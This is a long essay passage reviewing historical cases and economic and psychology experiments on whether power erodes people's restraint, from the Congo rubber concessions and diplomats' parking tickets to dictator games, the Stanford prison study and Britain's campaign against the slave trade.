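### What the rubber companies left behind

The European agents of the Congo rubber companies worked under oversight that rewarded them for the rubber they brought in. Lowes and Montero's *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* studies two large concessions, Abir and Anversoise, which Leopold II granted in 1892 and which lasted until 1906. Leopold was a majority shareholder in the companies. Each village man had to deliver about 4 kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks, which around Baringa took about ten days of every fourteen. Near one post, the companies locked up 44 village chiefs in a single month of 1902.

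The companies also generally recruited their armed sentries from other parts of the Congo. Lowes and Montero describe this as a deliberate policy to find men willing to use violence on the villagers. The companies evidently expected local men to hesitate, which is some evidence that ordinary restraint towards neighbours still existed in the region.

Lowes and Montero measure the effects by comparing people who live on either side of the old concession borders. Europeans had mapped little of the interior in 1892, so the contracts defined the concessions by river basins. Villages just inside a border should therefore have resembled villages just outside it, and the available data on rainfall, soil, disease and earlier social customs suggest that they did. In surveys from 2007 and 2014, people just inside had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than people just outside, where the average was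 about five, and were about 26 per cent less wealthy. Women and children were also shorter for their age.

The village chiefs may be part of the explanation. The companies removed or killed chiefs who wouldn't enforce the quotas and replaced them with others who would. In a separate survey of 520 people in the town of Gemena, Lowes and Montero found that chiefs in villages inside the old concession were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and did less to maintain roads and schools. But people from those villages were more trusting and more willing to share money. The researchers suggest that villagers learned to depend on one another when their chiefs stopped protecting them.

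These results measure lasting damage and are not direct evidence of why the agents behaved as they did. The agents could have been sadists, men afraid of losing their commissions, or decent people who gradually got used to what they were doing, and the gaps could have been the same. The villages outside the border were also under Leopold's rule, so the comparison measures only the extra harm from being in a concession, not whatever harm his government did on both sides. Some of the people who fled across the border may have been the more capable ones, which would exaggerate the gap, but the researchers calculate that this migration would have to have been very large to explain all of it.

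### Parking in New York

Rulers and colonial agents were free from punishment, but they also had soldiers, money to make and victims they often despised. Diplomats at the United Nations in New York had the same freedom from punishment with almost none of these other factors. Until late 2002, the police could ticket a diplomat's car, but nobody could make the diplomat pay. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, with fines totaling over $18 million.

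Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used diplomats' parking tickets in New York to compare officials from 149 countries. Their cars had a D on the plate and the city recorded each offence, so the diplomats could be identified, unlike Glaucon's shepherd, whose ring hid him. The offences were small but not harmless. The largest group, 43 per cent, were for stopping in loading zones, which usually meant blocking a driveway or business entrance, and another 7 per cent were for parking in front of fire hydrants. Many took place late at night and well away from the United Nations, so the pressure of work doesn't explain them.

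In October 2002 the State Department allowed New York City to take away the diplomatic plates of any car with three or more unpaid tickets. The city had already punished 30 countries as a warning to the others. Unpaid violations fell by about 98 per cent, from some 196 a year for the average country to fewer than 4.

The table shows seven of the countries. A higher corruption score means that experts and investors thought the country more corrupt in 1998.

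| Country | Diplomats in 1998 | Corruption score | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 9 | −1.07 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 24 | 0.25 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 25 | 1.01 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 16 | −1.00 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Colombia | 16 | 0.61 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Japan | 47 | −1.16 | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| Norway | 12 | −2.35 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

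Unpaid parking violations fell immediately, so most of the diplomats who stopped in November 2002 must have been the same people who had been committing them that summer, and their characters would not have changed in so few months. For diplomats like the Kuwaitis, nearly all the restraint after 2002 was due to enforcement.

But the Norwegians and the Japanese had the same immunity and didn't use it. In all, 22 of the 149 countries averaged zero unpaid tickets per diplomat, to one decimal place, over the five years in which they could have parked anywhere. Glaucon would have expected everyone to behave like the Kuwaitis. (A few of the zeros are less impressive than they look, because the data count only unpaid tickets. Turkish and Omani diplomats often parked illegally but then paid the fine. That is a kind of restraint too, since nobody could have made them pay.)

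Fisman and Miguel link these differences to what diplomats had learned at home. In their main analysis, moving from Nigeria's level of corruption to Norway's cuts unpaid tickets by about 80 per cent, and national income doesn't account for this. But there are exceptions to the pattern, such as Kuwait and Colombia. The simple correlation between the corruption ranking and tickets per diplomat is only about 0.18 in size, so the ranking alone accounts for around 3 per cent of the variation between countries.

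A Norwegian diplomat might also have behaved well for fear of trouble at home. Fisman and Miguel looked for signs of this, but a search of 504 European news outlets found only 25 stories on diplomats' parking violations, nearly all about the problem in general. Diplomats who collected tickets early in their posting didn't leave New York any sooner, and a former city commissioner said that missions rarely if ever punished their staff over tickets. Ambassadors may still have reprimanded staff privately, but this evidence makes internalised restraint the more likely explanation for most of the well-behaved missions.

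Diplomats from countries that received American economic aid had roughly half as many unpaid parking tickets as others, after statistical controls. Fisman and Miguel interpret this as goodwill towards the United States. It could just as well reflect caution by governments that needed American money, and we can't tell which from the ticket data.

Unpaid tickets also increased the longer a diplomat stayed. The proportional increase was steepest among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, who had started with very few, and almost all of it came before enforcement began. Their scruples seem to have lasted for a while and then begun to weaken, as with Sophia Auld.

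The increase is probably much smaller than the article reports, however. It gives a rise of 8.4 per cent for each additional month in New York, which would multiply a diplomat's violations almost sevenfold in two years. But the calculation uses the logarithm of the number of months, so the result implies that violations rise by about 6 per cent each time the length of stay doubles, or by roughly 30 per cent between the first month and the twenty-fourth. The extra rise among diplomats from honest countries also stops being statistically significant when each diplomat is compared only with himself. There may be some erosion, but it is slow, and five years of impunity did not bring Norwegian diplomats to Kuwaiti levels of violations.

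A parking space is a small temptation, and someone who wouldn't block a fire hydrant for convenience might still take a bribe large enough to change his life. The Norwegians had also learned to park in a country where wardens give out tickets and people pay them, so their restraint may well have begun with enforcement, even though it continued without it.

### Mayors in their last term

Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so only those in their first term have to think about re-election. From 2003 the federal government chose towns by lottery and audited how they had spent federal money. Ferraz and Finan (2011) analysed the audit reports in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* and found that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 per cent less than mayors who couldn't. For an average town, the difference was about $55,000.

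Second-term mayors have already won two elections, so they might be better politicians and also better at stealing. To check, Ferraz and Finan compared them with first-term mayors who went on to win their next election. They also looked separately at towns where the sitting mayor had barely won or barely lost in 2000. The result held in both cases. It also held when they matched mayors on political experience, which makes it less likely that second-term mayors had just had longer to learn how to steal, though they accept that they can't entirely rule that out.

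The gap between mayors who could run again and those who couldn't nearly vanished in towns that had local media or a public prosecutor. Mayors with no election ahead of them seem to behave better if someone else may catch them. Even the mayors who could run again took nearly three quarters as much as those who couldn't.

Later evidence makes the 27 per cent estimate seem less certain. Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025), in *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, used a language model to classify all 2,197 audits from 2003 to 2015, about 185,000 pages. They too found less corruption among first-term mayors, but the difference was smaller and was statistically significant on only one of three measures. The difference was large in the years that Ferraz and Finan studied, close to zero from 2005 to 2012, and large again from 2013 to 2015. The model's classifications matched those of human coders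 slightly less closely than the coders' matched one another's, but the hand-coded data also show the difference disappearing after 2004.

One likely reason is that prosecutors became more active. Mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face prosecution than those elected in 2000, and the risk then fell for those elected in 2012. When both first-term and second-term mayors fear prison, the prospect of reelection adds little further restraint. Dahis and colleagues find that less honest newcomers from the Workers' Party, which was growing fast at the time, may also be part of the explanation.

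### Does power change people, or do the wrong people seek it?

Selection could still explain why some officials are worse than others to begin with. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan consider two ways an audit might reduce later corruption. Voters might remove corrupt mayors, which is selection, or sitting mayors might become more careful. Audits reduced later corruption by about 8 per cent, and the researchers concluded that most of this came from mayors' fear of legal consequences and little from better selection.

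Honesty is related to who wants a public job, but the direction varies by country. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) asked students in Bangalore to roll dice in private and report the results, paying them more for higher numbers. Students who reported improbably high numbers were more likely to want a government job. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test in Denmark and found that the more honest students preferred public service. A plausible explanation is that officials can expect income from bribes in India but not in Denmark. If so, impunity both attracts dishonest people to office and makes officials more likely to abuse their power.

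Voters also influence what kind of person holds power. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* describes a laboratory game in which players elected representatives to decide how much to contribute to a common fund. After the first round, the representatives who were re-elected had contributed significantly less than those who were voted out. Selfish players mostly voted for selfish candidates, and fair players for fair ones. But a representative who contributed little saved money for the people who had elected him, so they may have wanted someone who would be loyal to them and hard on outsiders.

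To separate the effect of office from the kind of person who wins it, researchers can compare people who barely won an election with people who barely lost. Both groups wanted power, and a few votes decided who got it, almost at random. Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig (2014) made this comparison for Indian state elections, using the statements of wealth that candidates have to file. Winners' assets grew by about 3 to 5 percentage points a year more than those of the runners-up, and ministers gained most. Office therefore made people richer, but it may have done so by giving them more opportunity to make money, without making them want it more.

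Daniel Enemark and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians*, come closer to testing whether holding office changes people. They recruited Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or lost an election and had them play for money in games that measured *reciprocity*, the tendency to return a favour. Those who had won office reciprocated more than those who had lost.

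Holding office seemed to make these politicians more responsive to other people. If power simply made people selfish, they should have become more likely to keep what other players gave them. Returning favours doesn't always benefit the public, though. An official who takes a bribe and then awards the contract is returning a favour, and so are legislators who trade votes. Enemark and colleagues mention both the benefits and the drawbacks.

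Zambian councillors also had good reasons to learn to reciprocate. They needed votes at the next election and help from other councillors in the meantime, and a councillor who never repaid anyone would soon have had no allies. Office gave them some authority but also made them dependent on more people than before. Leopold's agents in the Congo, by contrast, needed nobody's goodwill there. And because reciprocity is a response to someone who has given something first, we can't tell from the study how the same councillors would treat people who had nothing to give them.

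## Laboratory experiments that give people power over others

Economists use a simple game, the *dictator game*, to see how people treat someone who has nothing to give them. An experimenter gives one player some money, say $10, and the player decides how much of it, if any, to pass to a stranger who has no say. In the *ultimatum game*, the stranger can reject the split the first player proposes, and then neither gets anything. Experimenters usually assign the roles by lot, so the players with power aren't people who wanted it more than the others did.

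### With and without a veto

*Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) reports that about half of responders in the ultimatum game reject offers below 30 per cent. If responders cared only about money, they would accept a cent, and a proposer who also cared only about money would offer next to nothing. Because many responders reject low offers, a proposer who wants to make money has to offer much more than a cent, and in some studies the most profitable offer is half. Dictators, who needn't worry about rejection, give less. Christoph Engel pooled more than a hundred papers on dictator games in 2011 and found that players gave away 28 per cent on average, though 36 per cent of them gave nothing, as a player who cared only about money would.

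Suleiman (1996), in *Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game*, linked the ultimatum and dictator games with a number, δ, from 0 to 1. If the responder rejects an offer, each player gets δ times the share the proposer suggested. At δ = 0 this is the ordinary ultimatum game. At δ = 1 rejecting changes nothing, so the proposer is a dictator. In between, the responder can destroy only part of the money.

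Suppose the proposer has $10 and offers $2. The last column shows the most a proposer could sensibly offer if fear of rejection were the only motive. At δ = 0.9, for example, a proposer who offers nothing keeps $9 even if the responder rejects, so anyone who offers more than $1 must have some other motive.

| δ | Proposer gets after a rejection | Responder gets after a rejection | Largest offer that fear alone could justify |
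|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $10 |
| 0.5 | $4 | $1 | $5 |
| 0.9 | $7.20 | $1.80 | $1 |
| 1 | $8 | $2 | $0 |

Proposers offered less as δ rose and the responder's power fell. Standard game theory instead predicts that δ won't affect offers, because a responder who only wants money accepts any positive offer if rejecting it would leave him with less.

People who offer less when they have more power may have become less generous, or they may just have less to fear. In *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game*, Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing (2014) shifted the balance of power first towards one side, then the other. Offers changed, and so did the offers that responders would accept, but the amount players donated did not. This suggests that the stronger players were about as generous as before, and that generosity had only partly motivated their earlier offers.

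In Nicholas and Rai's *Are Efficient Bargaining Power Disparities Unfair?*, a responder who rejects the proposer's offer gets nothing, while the proposer still gets a fixed sum. That sum works like the stronger side's outside option in the grazing land example. When it was large, the average offer was lower than the average minimum that responders would accept. Selfish proposers also offered less than others, so having more power didn't make all proposers behave alike.

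According to *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, responders adjust too, and those who see their own position as weak accept unfair offers more often. They reject least in a version where rejecting punishes only themselves.

Gordon and Puurtinen (2025), in *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, tested something closer to Boehm's foraging band, in which the weak can restrain a bully only by acting together. They put 256 students into fixed groups of one proposer and three responders for 20 rounds. Responders had to pay into a joint pot to block the proposer's share, and the researchers made blocking easy, moderately easy, hard or impossible. Proposers divided the money more equally in the two easier conditions, even in the first round, before anyone had punished them. Responders were about as willing to act together when blocking was hard, but in that condition they put up with more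 inequality as the game went on.

### The helpless stranger

These findings all fit the bargaining account, in which the weaker side gets less as it becomes weaker. In *Less power or powerless?* (2008), Michel Handgraaf and colleagues also found that offers fell as recipients lost power, but offers rose again when recipients had no power at all. They attributed the rise to people seeing a recipient with a little power as an opponent but feeling responsible for one with none. An earlier experiment by Eric van Dijk and Riël Vermunt is consistent with this. According to *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings*, dictators in that experiment felt more strongly than ultimatum proposers that they ought to share the money fairly.

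Restraint doesn't always fall steadily as power grows, so extrapolating from "somewhat stronger" to "overwhelmingly stronger" may give the wrong answer. Two motives seem to produce restraint. Fear of rejection fades gradually as the other side weakens, while a feeling of responsibility appears only when the other side can do nothing. Hume made a similar division when he said that people would owe his imaginary weak creatures kindness but not justice.

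The recipients didn't expect this. They preferred more power to less and thought they would do especially badly with none. They had reason to want power, since dictators generally give less than proposers who face a full veto. But they were wrong to think that going from a little power to none would leave them worse off, which suggests that a token power to resist can be worse than none.

That upturn is hard to find in the historical cases. The villagers in the Congo concessions could hardly have been more helpless, but nobody's quota fell because of it. One obvious difference is that a student dictator is giving away only a few dollars that arrived a minute ago, and people are fairly relaxed about money like that. In *Influences of a Luck Game on Offers in Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, dictators ordinarily gave about 27 per cent, but those who had just doubled their money by luck gave about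 37 per cent. Earlier experimenters had found that people who felt entitled to the money gave less, and the rubber companies felt entitled to the rubber.

The feeling of responsibility also depends on what the dictator thinks he is supposed to be doing. The economist John List (2007) ran an ordinary dictator game in which 71 per cent of players gave something. When he added the option of taking a dollar from the other person, only 35 per cent gave anything. Players apparently inferred from the new option that the game was not about giving, so leaving the stranger's money alone seemed decent enough.

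### Bosses and kings

*Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011) reports an experiment in which one person could take everything. The experiment placed 280 undergraduates from two American universities in anonymous groups of four. Each group played once, and the payment procedure also hid each person's choices from the experimenters.

In one version of the game, each of four players starts with $10 and can put any of it into a group fund. The experimenters triple the fund and divide it equally, so each player, including the contributor, gets 75 cents for every $1 contributed. Each player goes home with $30 if everyone contributes everything, and with $10 if nobody contributes anything.

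In the other version, the group fund starts with $120. Each player can take out up to $30, but gets only $1 for every $3 he removes. The possible payoffs are the same as before, but the money starts as common property instead of belonging to each player.

Cox and his co-authors then varied the power. In some groups all four players moved at once. In others, three moved first, and the fourth, a "boss", saw what they had done before making the same kind of choice. In the rest the fourth player was a "king", who also moved last but could take as much of the fund as he liked. The first three knew this in advance. (Researchers have since run a version of the experiment with language models as the players.)

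Groups of equals earned the most, groups with a boss earned less, and groups with a king earned the least. The drop under kings was clear in both versions, but the drop under bosses was clear only in the version that began with private money. Part of the drop under kings came from the other three players, who cooperated less when they knew a king was coming.

Kings took far more when the money had started out in common than when the others had contributed it from their own pockets. When the others had contributed the money, the fund held about $47.50 on average, and kings removed a net average of 63 cents, though some may have added money while others took a lot. When the money had started out in common, the first three players left about $70 in the fund, and the average king took about $48. Cox and colleagues report this as $18.16 because they count only what kings took beyond the $30 that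 any ordinary player could have taken.

Everyone ended up worse off than if all four had left the fund alone. A king who removes $3 gets $1 but loses his 75-cent share of the $3, so he gains 25 cents while the other three lose a total of $2.25. The average king removed $48, which gained him about $4 and cost the others $36 in total. He ended up with roughly $21.60 instead of $30, and the others had $11 each.

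A king who cared only about money would have emptied the fund in both versions. Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to reciprocity. In the first version, anything in the fund is a gift from the other players, and people are reluctant to rob someone who has just been generous to them. In the second, the fund starts full, so the king notices what the others have already taken. The kings may instead have had a rule against taking other people's property and not thought it covered money that belonged to nobody in particular. With the same power over the same sums, the kings behaved much worse when it was less obvious that they were robbing anyone.

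Each version had only 19 kings, and Cox and colleagues had doubled that part of the sample after noticing the difference, to make sure it was real. The result would be more convincing if another team had found it with new participants.

### Leaders who knew the rule

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people would break a rule they had just endorsed.

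They began with a simpler experiment on 478 business students in Switzerland, 162 of whom were randomly chosen as leaders. Each leader had one or three followers, who sat in the same room but didn't know which leader was theirs. The leader decided how to pay himself and his followers. He could keep the default payments, share more evenly, or take 50 extra points for himself, which took 60 from the followers. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 points and took 180 from the followers.

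Leaders with one follower and three options chose to enrich themselves at the group's expense about 39 per cent of the time. The figure was 61 per cent for leaders with three followers, 59 per cent for those with a fourth option, and 78 per cent for those with both.

Before the second experiment, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. Eighty-one per cent said he should keep the default, which paid the leader 100 points and a follower 70, and 16 per cent said he should split the money evenly. Only 3 per cent approved of the selfish option. The researchers announced these results, then chose leaders and had them make fifteen decisions in three stages. Each leader started with one follower. In the second stage, 72 of the 168 leaders got two more followers, and in the third the same 72 also got the very selfish option.

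Of the leaders who had said that taking the extra points was wrong, 47 per cent of those whose power never grew didn't take them at all in the last two stages, compared with 19 per cent of those who gained power. The estimated chance that a leader would choose selfishly all five times in a stage rose from 20 to 25 to 39 per cent for those who gained power, and stayed at around 14 per cent for the rest.

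The new leaders broke the rule because breaking it had become more attractive. They got their power by lot, so a selection effect can't explain the gap. They had also had little time to change as people, and they hadn't forgotten the rule, which they had heard that morning.

But giving leaders more power here also changed two other things. First, the followers' total loss stayed the same, so when a leader had three followers, each lost 20 points instead of 60. Taking a little from each of three people may feel less bad than taking a lot from one. Second, the fourth option was a bigger temptation, worth an extra $3 a round instead of $1, and its presence may have made the ordinary selfish option look moderate. In the second experiment, most of the change came with the fourth option, and the effect of adding followers was too small to be sure of. The results show that many people will break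 a rule they believe in for an extra $3 a round, but they are weaker evidence that having power over more people corrupts leaders.

Leaders who scored high on a questionnaire about honesty took less at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of having more power. Conduct worsened most among leaders with both a lot of power and a lot of testosterone. That last result depends on a fairly small number of people, and men had more than five times as much testosterone as women, so it is hard to separate the hormone's effect from other differences between the sexes. I wouldn't rely much on it without a replication.

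In real life, people often gain power through their own actions. *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members' Decision-Making Behavior* describes an experiment in which players could win the stronger position by reporting a false number.

*In-Organization Ethics* found that players who lied gave less than honest players when the other side was powerless, but offered more than honest players when the other side had a veto. Someone who saw only the games with a veto might have concluded that the liars were more generous.

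### Feeling powerful

Psychologists have mostly been more interested in how powerful people come to see others than in what they take. In 1972 the American psychologist David Kipnis had 28 business students manage four unseen workers. The workers didn't exist, and Kipnis had written their output in advance, so every manager supervised the same satisfactory performance. Half the managers could raise or cut pay, transfer workers or fire them, while the other half could only try to persuade them.

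The managers with power tried to influence the workers more often and thought less of their work. They were also less keen to meet them, and tended to think the workers tried hard because of the manager's power rather than because they wanted to do well. This last belief is difficult for a manager to correct, because a manager who always threatens people never finds out whether they would have worked anyway.

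Kipnis's account resembles what Douglass described in Sophia Auld, whose opinion of him fell after she began to treat him badly. But the experiment included only 28 students and lasted less than an afternoon.

Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed a more general explanation in 2003, the *approach/inhibition theory*. People with power have more rewards within reach and fewer threats to worry about, so they pay attention to what they want and act on it. People without power watch for danger and hold back. On this theory, power removes people's hesitation to act on wishes they already had, so kind people might become more openly kind and greedy people more openly greedy.

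The most popular example is an experiment that Keltner and a colleague never published in a journal. They put students into groups of three, made one student in each group the judge of the other two, and later brought in a plate of five biscuits. The judges were more likely than the others to take a second biscuit.

Gerben van Kleef and colleagues tested a more serious prediction in *Power, distress, and compassion* (2008). Participants told each other, face to face, about something that had made them suffer. Listeners who generally felt more powerful were less distressed by what they heard and felt less compassion. The researchers measured this sense of power and didn't assign it, so people may come to feel powerful because they are less easily upset.

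Psychologists often assign power with a simple writing task. They ask one group to write about a time when they had power over someone, and another group to write about a time when someone had power over them. Adam Galinsky and colleagues did this in 2006, then asked 57 students to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. The E can be drawn to look right either to the person drawing it or to someone facing them. A third of those who had written about having power drew it to look right to themselves, compared with 12 per cent of those who had written about lacking it. Galinsky and colleagues concluded that power makes people worse at taking another person's point of view.

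The letter E result became famous, but a later replication failed. In 2016, Many Labs 3, a project in which researchers at 20 universities repeated ten well-known experiments, tested it on thousands of participants and found practically no difference. Galinsky's paper contained other experiments that Many Labs 3 didn't repeat, so the idea that power makes people less aware of others' perspectives may still be partly right, but the letter E result isn't good evidence for it.

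Writing exercises of this sort have more general problems. Participants remember having power but don't have it during the experiment, and they may guess what the researcher expects, as Bendahan and colleagues point out. Comparing people who recall having power with people who recall lacking it also can't show which group the exercise changed.

The most encouraging result in the field comes from Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012). They asked students how central traits such as fairness and compassion were to their self-image, which psychologists call *moral identity*. The students then wrote about either power or an ordinary day, and could take between 0 and 10 points from a shared pool. Those who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who wrote about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong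 one took about 5.5. A survey of working adults found a similar pattern.

If that is right, power makes some people better, contrary to what Glaucon argued. But Bendahan and colleagues gave people real power and real money, and found that honest leaders got worse too. The two questionnaires don't measure quite the same thing, and it may be easier to feel responsible after remembering having power than to turn down money. I'd give more weight to the experiment with real money.

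### Fraud and hypocrisy

Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, co-authored some of the best-known work on power. In 2011 he admitted that he had made up data for years, often giving invented results to colleagues who believed they were real. Investigators at the three universities where he worked found fraud in 55 of his papers, and journals have retracted 58.

In 2010 Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky published a paper claiming that power makes people hypocrites, who judge others more strictly while behaving worse themselves. In one experiment, students rolled dice in private and reported the result to earn lottery tickets. Honest reports would have averaged about 50. Students made to feel powerless reported an average of 59, and those made to feel powerful reported 70, although the powerful group had condemned cheating more strongly.

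That paper is not among the retracted ones, and treating it as fraudulent would be unfair to Lammers and Galinsky. But it relies on the same kind of brief exercise as the experiment with the letter E, so its findings need independent support.

Aldo Rustichini and Marie Claire Villeval (2014) asked people which divisions of money were fair, had them divide real money in games a week later, and then asked again. Before they played, people's ideas of fairness already favoured whichever side had more bargaining power, and the weaker side largely agreed. After playing, many players changed their idea of fairness to fit what they had done. Those who had been selfish in the stronger position changed it most.

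Lammers and his co-authors describe people who keep a strict rule for others, while Rustichini and Villeval describe a slightly different kind of hypocrisy, in which people loosen the rule after breaking it. The second kind is more worrying in the long run, because a person who has revised the rule no longer has anything to feel guilty about.

### Two mock prisons

In August 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo turned a basement at Stanford University into a prison. He had chosen 24 young men because they seemed normal, and he assigned them to be guards or prisoners by coin toss. The guards woke prisoners at night, made them do press-ups and humiliated them. Zimbardo had planned a two-week experiment but stopped it after six days. For decades he said that he had given the guards little direction, and that the role and the situation had made ordinary people cruel.

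In 2019 the French researcher Thibault Le Texier published a very different account, based on the archives. The experimenters had told the guards what sort of results they wanted and given them rules and a timetable. Many of the rules came from a mock prison that a student named David Jaffe had set up in a dormitory a few months before. Jaffe became Zimbardo's warden, and in a recording he urges a reluctant guard to be tougher for the sake of the research. The guards didn't realise they were subjects too, and several thought they were helping the experimenters study the prisoners.

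The guards in the Stanford experiment had superiors who encouraged harshness, as Leopold's agents did, and some guards still held back. Zimbardo himself counted only about a third of them as cruel. The experiment is poor evidence that power corrupts by itself and somewhat better evidence that people will mistreat others when an authority they respect tells them that doing so serves a good cause.

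The volunteers may not have been ordinary either. In 2007 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed two newspaper advertisements, one for "a psychological study of prison life" and another that was identical but omitted "of prison life". The men who answered the prison advertisement scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism and narcissism, and lower on empathy. Assigning roles by coin toss can't remove this selection effect, because the toss comes after people have volunteered.

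Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran another mock prison in Britain in December 2001, with 15 men, for a BBC television series. They didn't tell the five guards how to behave. The guards were uncomfortable with their power, disagreed about how to use it and never became a united group. The prisoners united, and on the sixth day they broke out and ended the regime. Guards and prisoners then set up a commune, but it soon had problems, and some of the men began planning a much harsher regime with themselves in charge. The researchers stopped the study on the eighth day.

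Zimbardo objected that the men in the BBC study were performing for television, and to some extent they probably were. But his own guards were performing for him, and this may explain much of the difference in conduct, because the BBC guards expected viewers to judge them. The BBC prisoners also outnumbered the guards two to one and could overthrow them, so the guards never had the kind of power an armed force has over a village. Both studies had so few guards that one or two strong personalities could have changed the outcome.

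### Ten dollars and an hour

No ethics committee would let a researcher give someone real power over another person's life, so all this evidence comes from mild cases. One limit is the small amount of money at stake. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith (1996) noted in *On expectations and the monetary stakes in ultimatum games* that players in ultimatum experiments typically divided no more than $10. When they raised the sum to $100, offers hardly changed. In 2011, Steffen Andersen and colleagues used much larger stakes in poor villages in north-east India, where the largest sum was worth many months' wages. Proposers there offered a smaller share as the sum grew, and almost nobody refused at the largest sum, so the right to refuse was worth less to people who couldn't afford to use it. The instructions had nudged proposers towards low offers so that the researchers could see how people responded to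 them.

Laboratory experiments also give people power only briefly. Bendahan's leaders held it for part of a morning, and even the Stanford guards had it for less than a week. Sophia Auld and the diplomats in New York changed over months or years. The experiments may mostly end before people's scruples fade, which would make power look safer than it is. They may also make it look more dangerous, because a student who will never see the other player again has no chance to grow fond of him.

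Experimenters are also watching, or players suspect they are. When Hoffman and another group of colleagues ran a dictator game in 1994 in which even they couldn't tell who had given what, about two thirds of the dictators gave nothing. This suggests that some of the kindness in ordinary dictator games is enforced restraint, with the experimenter as the enforcer. Ruth, who left her neighbour's tools alone because people would talk, would have looked generous in the ordinary version.

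Finally, most of the players were students in rich countries. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* reports that responders among the Gusii of Kenya almost always reject very unfair offers, while those among the Shuar of Ecuador almost always accept them. Studying only one of these groups would therefore give the wrong idea of how responders behave in general. Students aren't necessarily kinder than other players, though, since dictators who weren't students gave away more in Engel's pooled data.

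## Cases in which the strong restrained themselves

A student who gives a stranger $3 in a laboratory is being kind, but the experiment doesn't show what he would do if kindness required a larger sacrifice. Governments have sometimes given up far more, apparently for people who could neither repay nor hurt them. Such cases should be rare if bargaining power alone explained how the strong treat the weak. For each case, it helps to know what the strong gave up, whether anyone could have punished them for abandoning restraint, whether they depended on the weak, and how long the restraint lasted.

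### Britain and the slave trade

Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic. British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar, mostly with slave labour. Parliament nevertheless banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in the colonies, and the Royal Navy spent decades chasing other countries' slave ships.

*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) describes Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade as the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. It estimates that the campaign took about 5,000 British lives, mainly through disease, and 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23 per cent of national income in the late twentieth century.

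| Source of loss | Share of national income, yearly average (%) |
|---|---|
| Patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55 |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices in Britain | 0.24 |

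These rows add up to 1.95, not 1.78. Leaving out the exports to West Africa gives exactly 1.78, so Kaufmann and Pape may have already counted those exports as part of the slave trade.

The historian Alan Lester objects that campaigners for a naval memorial have used the total as if the navy's West Africa Squadron alone had consumed 2 per cent of the economy. The patrols, diplomacy and courts together took 0.05 per cent. Most of the rest is money that Britons would have made or saved by continuing to trade and exploit slaves. Lester is right about the squadron, but the larger figure is the better measure of what restraint cost, because anyone who stops exploiting people gives up the profit from it. It is also less certain, because it depends on a guess about how British trade would have grown with slavery.

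The Africans on the ships couldn't punish Britain for continuing the slave trade, and no foreign power was pressing Britain to end it. France and the United States resented British searches of their ships for slaves. Britain depended on slaves for labour, but it had been getting that labour by force, so it didn't need their goodwill.

Kaufmann and Pape don't think sympathy for Africans explains the campaign. By the mid-eighteenth century, most Britons already considered slavery immoral but did nothing about it. The historian Christopher Brown says in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* that this gap between holding a principle and feeling compelled to act on it is one of the main subjects of his book. Those who acted were largely Protestant Dissenters (Methodists, Baptists, Quakers and others outside the Church of England). They saw slavery as part of a corrupt system that also oppressed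 them at home, and many feared that God would punish England for it.

After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of voters. In the elections from 1835 to 1857, the two main parties' shares of the vote differed by only 4 to 16 percentage points, so neither party could risk offending the Dissenters. Kaufmann and Pape call this a *saintly logroll*, in which politicians who don't much care about a moral cause adopt it because they need the support or respectability of a minority who do. In 1841 the Whig government tried to cut the duties on foreign sugar, much of which slaves had grown, and it fell after thirty-three of its own members of Parliament deserted it.

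So ministers did face enforcement, but from British voters rather than from the people being protected. The voters are harder to classify. Someone who expects God to punish his country doesn't believe he is beyond punishment, even with Glaucon's ring. But fear of God can't fully explain their opposition to the slave trade. In 1789 a group of 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the trade as inhuman, although they said they expected abolition to reduce their exports to Africa.

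Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain had economic motives for abolition, since the Caribbean sugar economy was declining and abolition suited the country's new industrialists. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the sugar colonies were flourishing when Parliament acted, and a reviewer in The New York Review of Books judged that he had undercut a vital part of Williams's case. The figures support Drescher. World sugar production reached a record in 1805. In the thirty-five years after the ban, production fell by nearly a quarter in the British West Indies and more than tripled in competing slave economies.

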